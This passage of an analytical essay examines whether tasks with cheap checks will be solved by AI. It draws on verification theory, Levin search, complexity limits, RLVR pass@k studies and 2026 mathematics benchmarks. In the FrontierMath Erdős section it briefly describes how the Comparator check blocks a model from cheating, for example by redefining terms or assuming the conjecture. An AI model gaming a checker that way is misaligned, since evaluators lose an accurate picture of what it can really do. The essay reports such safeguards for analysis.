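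He bases this partly on the history of pre-training. GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well to other kinds of text. Its successor learned from a broad sample of the internet and gained abilities that nobody had trained for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices in a way that amounted to simple statistics. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from competition mathematics to programming to many other tasks. Both stages of the pre-training history involve a score, since he counts next-word prediction among the objectives that can "scale to the moon". The history is therefore not evidence against a necessity claim that requires only some kind of score.

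Wei makes a remark that sounds like the necessity version in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, though the essay is about how to live. He writes that imitation is a good way to start, but "if you want to beat the teacher you must do on-policy RL". In on-policy RL, the learner makes its own attempts and learns from the resulting rewards. His evidence for machines is that models learn to solve mathematical word problems better through reinforcement learning than by imitating people's written solutions.

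Combined with his essay on verification, this yields an argument that he doesn't spell out:

1. A model that is to surpass its human teachers must learn from rewards for its own attempts.
2. Learning from rewards requires an environment that supplies them.
3. The ability to build such an environment is equivalent to the ability to verify solutions.
4. So a model can surpass its teachers only where someone can verify solutions.

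The third step comes from the essay on verification, which treats the two abilities as equivalent. The argument doesn't establish narrow necessity, because it doesn't show that verification has to be automatic or quick. Experts could supply the rewards slowly. The argument's first step is also life advice, and Wei was thinking of researchers who copy a colleague's habits without having the colleague's strengths, so it would be unfair to count him as a defender of the necessity version on that basis.

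Silver and Sutton defend a version of the necessity claim. They write that imitating people, in isolation, "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics and tasks. In their view, feedback from experts doesn't solve this problem if the experts judge an action before seeing its consequences, because an agent trained on such "prejudgement" can't discover a strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. They argue that to find ideas that go far beyond what people know, it is "necessary to use grounded rewards", meaning signals that come from the environment.

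Silver and Sutton's distinction between prejudgment and grounded reward does not depend on whether feedback comes from a person or a machine, or on how quickly it arrives. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, but someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is supplying a grounded reward. Slow processes can also supply one, as in their example of an agent that learns from measured carbon dioxide levels. The environment can also be a computer. They cite AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

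Silver and Sutton's claim is far from narrow necessity and stricter than broad necessity, under which an expert's opinion of the recipe would count as a signal. If an AI trained entirely on experts' prior opinions came up with ideas far beyond existing knowledge, that would refute Silver and Sutton's claim but not broad necessity.

The statement that prejudgement "usually" leads to a ceiling allows exceptions. The statement that uses "necessary" does not, but it concerns only ideas that go far beyond human knowledge, which is a higher bar than superhuman performance. An AI that had absorbed all published medicine and never got tired might diagnose patients better than any doctor without discovering anything new. If it had trained without a check, it would be a counterexample to a necessity claim about superhuman performance, but not to the narrower published claim.

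The chapter is unclear about answer keys. Silver and Sutton praise DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, which used answer keys for mathematics, but they also warn that a model trained to match experts' answers may inherit the experts' mistakes. They suggest that an AI trained 300 years ago might have reasoned about every physical problem in Newton's terms, and that correcting it would have taken experiments. This is hardly a concern in school mathematics, where the key is right. In a science with open questions, checking answers against a key automatically would still be quick and easy, but it would be ungrounded.

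Sutton's 2001 principle that an AI can keep knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself" is the clearest necessity claim of the statements discussed here. Unlike the necessity version, it applies to everything the system knows, including ordinary facts about where the doors are, and is not limited to superhuman performance. It also makes the requirement a matter of degree. Deep Blue met it only for its choice of moves, but Sutton thought the backgammon program TD-Gammon went further, because it could also assess and improve its own scoring formula.

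Sutton did not expect such checks to be easy, but he thought the effort was unavoidable. In a note written the day before he stated the principle, Sutton (2001) points out that anyone can enter "there is a book on the table" into a computer in a few words. To verify the statement, a robot has to know what seeing and picking up a book would be like, which takes much more detail. Wei's Sudoku example is the reverse, because a Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check.

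In the note, Sutton also explains what self-verification would involve. A robot with a chair detector relies on people to tell it which objects are chairs. If the robot can try to sit and measure whether it succeeded, it can check and correct its own idea of what can be sat on. Sutton distinguishes this from merely connecting knowledge to the senses. A robot may recognise a doorway with its camera, bump into it, and learn nothing because no part of the system registers the collision as a mistake.

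A program that marks answers against a key would satisfy narrow necessity, but perhaps not Sutton's principle. The program runs automatically, but people wrote the key, and the model no longer has it after training. Whether the model can then verify its own answers depends on what it learned in training. Sutton's principle doesn't imply that Wei's law is true or false, since an AI could verify its own knowledge with great difficulty on some tasks and fail to solve others that are easy to check.

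### Becoming capable and being safe to use

Some statements about verification concern what happens after a model has become capable. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI gets better at carrying out work, the limit on economic growth becomes people's capacity to check the results. They describe two costs. Computing power and accumulated knowledge push down the cost of automating a task, while the time and experience of human reviewers keep up the cost of verifying it. Comparing the two gives four kinds of work:

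| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The Runaway Risk Zone makes sense only if AI can do work that people can't afford to check, so the paper is inconsistent with any claim that AI needs affordable human checking to be capable. The zone doesn't refute narrow necessity, because the AI might have learned the work with the help of automatic checks on similar problems with known answers.

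Suppose a hospital wants 10,000 patient summaries. A doctor needs 12 minutes to write one and 10 minutes to check one against the records. An AI writes them at almost no cost, and 99% are correct. If doctors check every summary, the hospital saves only 2 minutes on each, or about 333 hours in total. If nobody checks, it saves 2,000 hours, but about 100 faulty summaries go into the files and nobody knows which. The AI is equally capable in both cases. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards skipping the checks, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk. They also doubt that a second AI could do the checking, since it may share the first one's blind spots.

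The paper has one sentence that sounds like the strong version: "Any task that can be reduced to a metric can be industrialized". Like Karpathy's statement, it has "can" where Wei's has "will". The Human Artisan Zone is another reason for some caution about this reading, because it contains work that people can feasibly verify but that is still hard for AI. If checks by people count as verification, these tasks are exceptions to the strong version, or at least tasks that AI has not solved yet. If only automatic checks count, the zone is compatible with the strong version.

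Catalini and colleagues offer another explanation for part of the pattern that Wei and Karpathy describe. The first AI products to catch on produced conversation, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge in seconds. Businesses may have adopted AI for these tasks because the customer could easily check the results, whatever role checks had played in training. Evidence that companies use AI mostly for work that is easy to verify therefore can't show by itself that AI is more capable at such work, and someone would have to measure performance directly to find out.

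Everyday remarks often leave this distinction unclear. "AI can't do tax law, because nobody can check its advice" might mean that developers lack a signal to train on, or that a client would be unwise to rely on the advice. Better training data could solve the first problem without solving the second.

### The statements side by side

| Author | Date | Version | Kind of check meant | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
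| Sutton | November 2001 | Necessity, for creating and maintaining knowledge | The system's own, at whatever cost | None |
| Silver and Sutton | 2025 | Necessity, for ideas far beyond human knowledge | Signals from the environment, including slow ones and reports from people affected | None |
| Wei, on ease of training | July 2025 | Weak | Any, judged by his five properties | None |
| Wei, on solvable tasks | July 2025 | Strong | Easy checks, including physical measurements if they are quick and work at scale | None |
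| Wei, forecast | July 2025 | Strong, for fewer problems | Checks with all five properties | "The next few years" |
| Karpathy, *Verifiability* | November 2025 | Near strong for verifiable tasks, weak overall | Automatic rewards for repeated attempts | None |
| Amodei, interviewed by Patel | February 2026 | Strong for coding, mildly weak overall | Not defined; coding is the main example | One or two years for coding, ten years for nearly everything |
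| Catalini and colleagues | February 2026 | None of the three; a condition for safe use | People reviewing the output | None |
| Karpathy | April 2026 | Weak, with laboratories' priorities as a second cause | Automatic rewards, or panels of AI judges | None |

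## Does a cheap check guarantee that a solution can be found?

The best theoretical case for the strong version is a search method that goes back to a two-page 1973 paper by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. It applies to any problem whose solutions a computer can quickly test, and it needs no training data or understanding of the problem. If a solution exists, the method eventually finds it, and no other program is faster by more than a constant factor, though that factor is usually enormous.

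### Running every program at once

Levin search runs all possible programs in parallel. Most are useless. Some never stop and some just print "Hello World", as *Algorithmic Information Theory* points out, so the search has to check every output and discard the failures. Each program gets a share of the computing time that halves with each additional bit of length. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, and an 11-bit program gets 1/2,048.

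A single computer can do this in rounds. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version in which each round has a time limit t. A program of length l runs for up to t × 2^−l steps, and if no output passes the check, t doubles and the search starts again. If the best program is l bits long, the search takes about 2^(l+1) times as long as running that program alone. This factor depends on the program's length but not on the size of the problem, so it is the same for a small Sudoku and a huge one.

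A 100-bit program takes up about as much space as a 13-letter word, which is very short for a program that does anything useful. Searching for it would take about 2.5 × 10^30 times as long as running it. If the program ran in a microsecond, the search would take about 8 × 10^16 years, or nearly six million times the age of the universe. For a 20-bit program that ran in a microsecond, the search would take about two seconds.

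*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* notes that Levin search is effective only if the check is fast, because the search has to test so many wrong answers. But a fast check doesn't shrink the factor. Marcus Hutter later found a method that avoids both the factor and the need for a fast check, partly by searching through proofs about programs. According to *The New AI*, the proof search adds a fixed delay that may also be huge.

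If it has no deadline, the strong version is trivially true, at least for problems whose solutions a computer can write down and test. Even a program that tried every string of characters in order of length would eventually find a solution if one exists, and would run forever if none does.

Levin search can be faster if it starts with better guesses. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version that gives each program a share of the time equal to its assigned probability, instead of a share fixed by its length. If the right program has probability P, the search takes roughly 1/P times as long as running that program alone. *The New AI* describes adjusting these probabilities after each solved problem to speed up later searches. Training a language model has a similar effect, because it concentrates probability on text that resembles good answers.

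### The price of a rare success

For a language model, the number that matters is p, the chance that one attempt at a problem passes the check. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* explains, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k ≈ 1 − e^(−pk)

For a 95% chance of success, pk has to be about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. If each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, the bill depends on p as follows:

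| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for 95% | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 3,000 | $3 |
| 10^−6 | 3 million | $3,000 |
| 10^−9 | 3 billion | $3 million |
| 10^−12 | 3 trillion | $3 billion |

The check could be the same in every row. If it took one second, checking the 3 trillion attempts in the last row would take about 95,000 years of processor time, so even a quick check requires a lot of computation in total when successes are rare enough.

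A check does make rare successes usable. If each attempt has a probability p = 10^−3 of being correct, 3,000 attempts will produce about three correct answers. A program that can recognise a correct answer will find them, but a majority vote probably won't. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* reports that in earlier experiments on mathematics and programming, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew, while the accuracy of majority voting levelled off.

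### Learning needs a first success

Reinforcement learning can raise p, which makes it much more powerful than sampling from a fixed model. But it usually needs some successes first. DeepSeek's algorithm, for example, gets no signal from a group of attempts at one problem if they all fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model is therefore least likely to learn from the problems it most needs to learn from.

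At p = 10^−3, a group of 64 attempts contains a success only about 6% of the time:

1 − 0.999^64 ≈ 0.06

Training can still get started when successes are rare, because each success makes the next one more likely. But if each attempt has a 10^−12 chance of success, only about one group of attempts in 16 billion contains a success. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run had about 5.3 million attempts. If DeepSeek had used them all on one problem this hard, the chance of even one success would have been about 1 in 190,000.

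With a different scoring rule, a model can learn something from failed attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give each failed attempt a reward of −1 and don't subtract the group average, so the model becomes less likely to repeat its mistakes. Suppose one round of this training moved half of the model's probability away from the wrong answers it had tried and spread that half evenly enough to double p. Raising p from 10^−12 to 10^−3 would then take 30 rounds, and each would probably be harder than the last because the remaining mistakes would be more varied.

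Graded rewards can make a solution far easier to find than pass-or-fail rewards, even when both are equally quick to check. If a lock with a 12-digit code only opens or stays shut, a random guess has a 10^−12 chance of being right, and finding the code takes hundreds of billions of guesses on average. If the lock also displays how many digits are right, someone can change one digit at a time and find the code in little more than 100 guesses. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* mentions averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples as a substitute for graded rewards, but this doesn't help a model that fails every example, because its average is zero.

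Easier practice problems can also make the first success more likely. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model independently gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 10^−10, so it would almost never receive a reward. But if it can practise the steps separately, nearly every group of 64 attempts at a step will contain a success. Once practice has raised its success rate to 90% per step, it solves the ten-step problem about 35% of the time.

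A better starting model has the same advantage. If imitating human solutions raises p, the chance that a sample is correct, from 10^−12 to 10^−3, the cost of finding a solution by sampling falls from $3 billion to $3. Progress on a checkable task may therefore depend heavily on training that doesn't use the check.

### Problems that are quick to check and hard to solve

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. A problem belongs to the class P if some program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For a problem of size 100, n³ steps is a million, while 2^n steps, which is not polynomial, is about 10^30. A problem belongs to NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Strictly speaking, both classes contain yes-or-no questions, such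 as whether a puzzle has a solution.

Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved whether the reverse holds, but most researchers believe it doesn't. If they are right, some problems have quick checks but no quick general method of solution, even for an AI running on an ordinary computer. If P equals NP, Levin search already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time whenever solutions exist, although its constant factor could make it too slow to use in practice.

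This theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows, so it doesn't identify particular tasks that AI will fail at. The cases that people care about may be much easier. Airlines schedule crews and engineers verify chip designs with programs that often solve large cases of problems for which no fast general method is known. Cryptography offers better tests, because cryptographers want problems that are hard in nearly every case.

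A hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. Suppose someone picks 256 random bits, publishes their SHA-256 hash and deletes the bits. A computer can check a proposed input in about a microsecond. But there are about 10^77 possible inputs, and no published method finds a match much faster than trying them one by one. At 10^21 tries per second, trying them all would take about 4 × 10^48 years.

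None of the remedies from training seem to help here. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the hash, so an almost correct input looks no better than a random one, which rules out a graded reward. As far as anyone knows, practice on other hashes doesn't help a model invert this one. A good starting guess does help when the input isn't random. Hackers recover many passwords from their hashes by trying common passwords first, which makes p much higher.

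Factoring is another example. Many websites protect their traffic with 2,048-bit numbers, which have about 617 digits and are each the product of two large primes. Checking two proposed factors takes almost no time because it only requires multiplying them. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number of this kind with computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. With the best published methods for ordinary computers, factoring a 617-digit number would take billions of times as much work.

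No one has proved that factoring large numbers or inverting hashes is infeasible. The evidence is that many capable people have tried and failed to find a fast method. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't settle the question, because these two problems could be easy while others in NP are hard. A large enough quantum computer could also factor large numbers, using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. An AI might conceivably discover a fast method for ordinary computers, but the quick check gives little reason to expect one, since codebreakers have always had the same check.

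### What does "possible to solve" exclude?

Wei's law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and whether hash inversion is a counterexample depends on what he means by that.

If "possible to solve" means that a solution exists, hash inversion qualifies, because someone chose the input before deleting it. The law then predicts that AI will recover that input. Most cryptographers would consider this very unlikely, and much of the internet's security depends on their being right. The law is very probably false on this loose reading.

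A stricter reading is that some feasible amount of computation would find the solution. This excludes hash inversion if cryptographers are right. But usually no one can tell whether an unsolved problem meets this standard, so defenders of the law can't list the solvable problems in advance, as a fair test would require.

The strict reading can still be tested on tasks that are clearly feasible because people already do them routinely or a known program does them. If AI kept failing at such a task despite serious attempts to train it, even though the results were easy to check, that would count against the law. The law is hardest to test on problems that nobody has solved, which is also where its promise is most exciting.

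Wei later remarked that his rule doesn't cover how long AI would take. Taken literally, this makes the rule true even for inverting a hash, since trying every input would eventually work. But a program with no intelligence could do that, and Wei's forecast for "the next few years" makes sense only if computing time is limited.

A defender could fairly object that hash functions are odd counterexamples, because cryptographers design them to have no exploitable structure. With a drug or an engine part, there are usually near misses that work fairly well and simpler versions to practise on. This is a good reason to expect AI to solve many checkable tasks of practical value. But much of that success would then be due to the structure of the tasks, which the strong version leaves out. A more informative law would be that AI can solve a checkable task if there is some path from what the model can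 already do to a solution, and if that path is practical to follow.

### Does training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

How far such a path can take a model depends partly on whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes the model's existing successes more frequent, which researchers have argued about since 2025. If it does, a check can't help with problems that the model never solves.

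In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, to test whether reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning capacity. The choice of k matters because training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. For example, a model might solve each of two problems, A and B, on 5% of its attempts before training, and afterward solve A 90% of the time and B never. Its average accuracy would rise from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 would fall from almost 100% to 50%.

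Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. RLVR made models more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models (the same models before RLVR) caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what its trained version can do.

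Lucky guesses could inflate the results of this method. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they examined on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for 5 of 6 clear cases on the AIME. The programming results are more convincing because a random guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

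Whether an ability is "already in the base model" also depends on how many attempts count. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of tries, and they argue that their limits of 128 to 1,024 attempts are realistic. Those limits are reasonable, but they prevent the test from detecting large changes in very rare successes. If training raised the chance of success per attempt from 10^−12 to 10^−5, a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly record zero successes both before and after training, even though the expected number of attempts needed to find a solution would have fallen by a factor of ten million.

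Chen and colleagues replied that standard training hides real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and leave it unable to solve some other problems. They followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times in a row. The model became able to solve some of these during standard training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

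Some of the newly solved problems may reflect luck. If a model has a 10^−3 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts without having learned anything. Comparing the models' total scores is safer, because luck affects both. Chen and colleagues also developed a training method that concentrates on unsolved problems. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, while standard training lowered it to 46.7%. But the exam has only 30 problems, so the method solved just three more than the base model, 19 instead of 16. On three larger benchmarks, it scored within half a point of the base model. These results are good evidence that developers can prevent most of the losses that Yue and colleagues saw, but weaker evidence that training adds much to what the base model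 can solve.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tried to explain why studies disagree. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, showing it some digits much more often than others, and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct label. The share of images it could label correctly within k attempts shrank. That share did not shrink when they applied the same reinforcement learning to a network with random starting weights. Training on the rare digits helped at first, but the network then began to forget the common ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that language models behave similarly. On unfamiliar tasks, the models have little to forget, so gains on hard problems raise the total. In mathematics, which they have already practised heavily, forgetting can cancel the gains.

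*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) traces the problem to an earlier stage of training. If a model has already imitated correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning may have little left to discover. In experiments that skipped that stage and began reinforcement learning from a pre-training checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. This suggests that the starting point matters, but 32 attempts may be too few to settle the dispute, since base models sometimes need hundreds to catch up.

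*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right after training, but for which the base model's most likely answer was wrong. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29. Much of the benefit of short training came from learning to format answers properly, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that training changes which answers a model gives without changing its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

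In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report results that do not clearly support either side. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with RLVR, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' choices of next word or word fragment differed. This changed only about 4% of positions but raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, produced 35% of the gain alone.

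This could mean that the base model already had most of the ability, but a few choices can redirect a whole solution, and the answers with borrowed words were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Zhang and colleagues also tried *power sampling*, which makes a model favour answers it was already likely to give. At the setting they used, an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. If RLVR only sharpened existing preferences, power sampling should have worked about as well. It helped on an easier set of problems but brought no consistent gain on the AIME, perhaps partly because it often left long answers unfinished or repetitive.

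Even when training teaches a model a new strategy, the model may not use it on different problems. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes models that learned the intended strategy for their training task but fell back on a brittle alternative when the problems came from harder, unfamiliar domains, a failure that a check on the training task can't detect.

The largest reported expansion comes from Cai and colleagues, who trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with help from a teacher. In each round, the model attempted every problem 256 times, and the researchers selected 20 problems near the limit of its ability, half of them unsolved. The model learned to imitate the teacher's worked solutions to these, then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base models', whereas standard RLVR had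 lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that imitating a stronger model's solutions can take a model beyond its previous limits. In both cases the missing solutions came from a teacher rather than from the check, and that help isn't available for a problem that nobody has solved.

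## Have the tasks with cheap checks been solved?

In July 2025, Jason Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem that has all five of his properties "in the next few years". By late November 2026, models had mastered several collections of checkable problems on which earlier models had scored close to zero. People already knew how to solve most of those problems. AI had also produced striking results on checkable problems that nobody had solved before, but it still failed on such problems far more often than it succeeded.

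### Problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to measure AI progress. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and a program checks each answer against theirs. Epoch AI announced Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025. The best model at the time scored 6.25%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction market on later scores. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%.

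In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of that month. The comparison is inexact because the problem set changed, but the corrections alone can't explain a rise from about 6% to 100% in 14 months.

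OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 questions in the older version of Tier 4, so leaked answers could have inflated its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, although with so few problems the gap could be due to chance.

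In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules. The game automatically records whether the model has completed a level. People can finish all the games, but when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with another. The Standard harness is the software ARC Prize uses to connect any company's model to the games, and it lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The games and the check were the same, so the 37-point gain came from better memory.

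The Standard score is the one to use for comparing models, but the strong version requires only that some AI system succeeds, so the 99.9% is fair evidence for it. It is less certain that the performance is superhuman. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, but the best players may have done better.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Unlike a problem with a known answer, an open problem may be unsolvable, and nobody has yet found a route to a solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open. He looked for difficult problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them.

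Since there was no answer key, the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They could prove either a conjecture or its negation. A program called Comparator then checked that each submission proved exactly the statement in the benchmark, and ran the whole proof through Lean's core again. This blocks cheating, such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true or adding the conjecture as an assumption.

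Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 of computation and 72 hours. Astra resolved 2 of the 68, for $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", but this didn't count because it cost $405, which was over the limit.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. Across all these attempts, it resolved 5 of the 68 conjectures, for over $220,000 in total. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600, so about 98% of the money was spent on attempts that failed. Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, all of which failed, so its average chance of success per attempt on those conjectures was probably below 2%.

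Part of the difficulty was writing proofs in Lean so that they could be checked. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove a known result that Lean's library lacked. Astra may have found correct arguments that were too long for it to write out in Lean.

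That obstacle is shrinking. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic used a swarm of AI agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and in November it announced that the same job now took 30 hours. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports both figures and predicts that AI will eventually translate all of known mathematics. Answers to any conjecture that can be stated in Lean are already easy to check, and faster translation makes them easier to submit.

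Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the 68 conjectures, counted 17 as solved by 29 October. The count includes solutions by people, but many came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The check on these conjectures had not changed since August, so it can't explain the jump. OpenAI used a different model and did not require a Lean version of every proof.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computation, so the budgets were not wildly different from Epoch AI's. They report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, though Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third.

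OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which are the majority.

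The results look less overwhelming beside the number of problems that OpenAI gave the model, which was about 4,000:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published some result | 372 | 9% |
| OpenAI claims a full solution | about 234 | 6% |
| Lean has checked the main result | about 156 | 4% |

Solving even 4% of a large collection of open research problems would have seemed absurd in July 2025. But thousands of the problems remain unsolved, and OpenAI has not said which ones, though Sutherland thinks it should. Without the list, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model failed on problems whose solutions are easy to check, or on ones that mathematicians had good reason to think solvable.

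A Lean proof is valid however someone found it, so accepting the checked results doesn't require trusting OpenAI, but accepting its account of how it got them does. The company told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

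These conjectures fall outside a strict reading of Wei's forecast because Lean doesn't rank failed proofs. The problems that Google's AlphaEvolve works on fit the forecast better, because a program can rank the candidate solutions. In Google DeepMind's 2025 trial on more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75%, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short on about 5%. It improved on the best result for Wei's own example by packing the 11 small hexagons into a hexagon with sides of 3.931, down from 3.943, though a smaller one may exist.

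The trial came two months before Wei's essay, which cites AlphaEvolve as perhaps the greatest public example of his idea. Wei based his forecast partly on the trial, so the trial can't also test it.

### When the check is wrong

Lean can rule out errors of logic, but it can't check whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that its Lean statements matched the original problems. Sometimes the match is easy to confirm. One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers. The Lean statement of that result is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's library.

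Yang–Mills theory has been harder to settle. Physicists use it to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems is to prove that it exists as a rigorous mathematical object and has a further property, the "mass gap". In late October, OpenAI claimed a proof of existence. It convened a committee of five physicists, who checked that the Lean code matched the problem and accepted the result on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

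*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, disputes that this was the right statement. It points out that the official description of the prize problem accepts a weak kind of existence only if the solver also establishes other properties of the theory. The post argues that OpenAI has proved only the weak kind. If so, Lean correctly verified a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI advertised. A proof checker can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the problem requires.

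A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code does not match its paper. Hansen still thinks the code reflects a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

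Lean's check also doesn't show why a theorem is true. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the release's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Lean accepted the proof, but a day after the release hardly any people seemed to have understood it or the other proofs. Lean's check is an almost perfect measure of quality for someone who wants a correct theorem, but it misses much of what makes a proof good for someone who wants an explanation.

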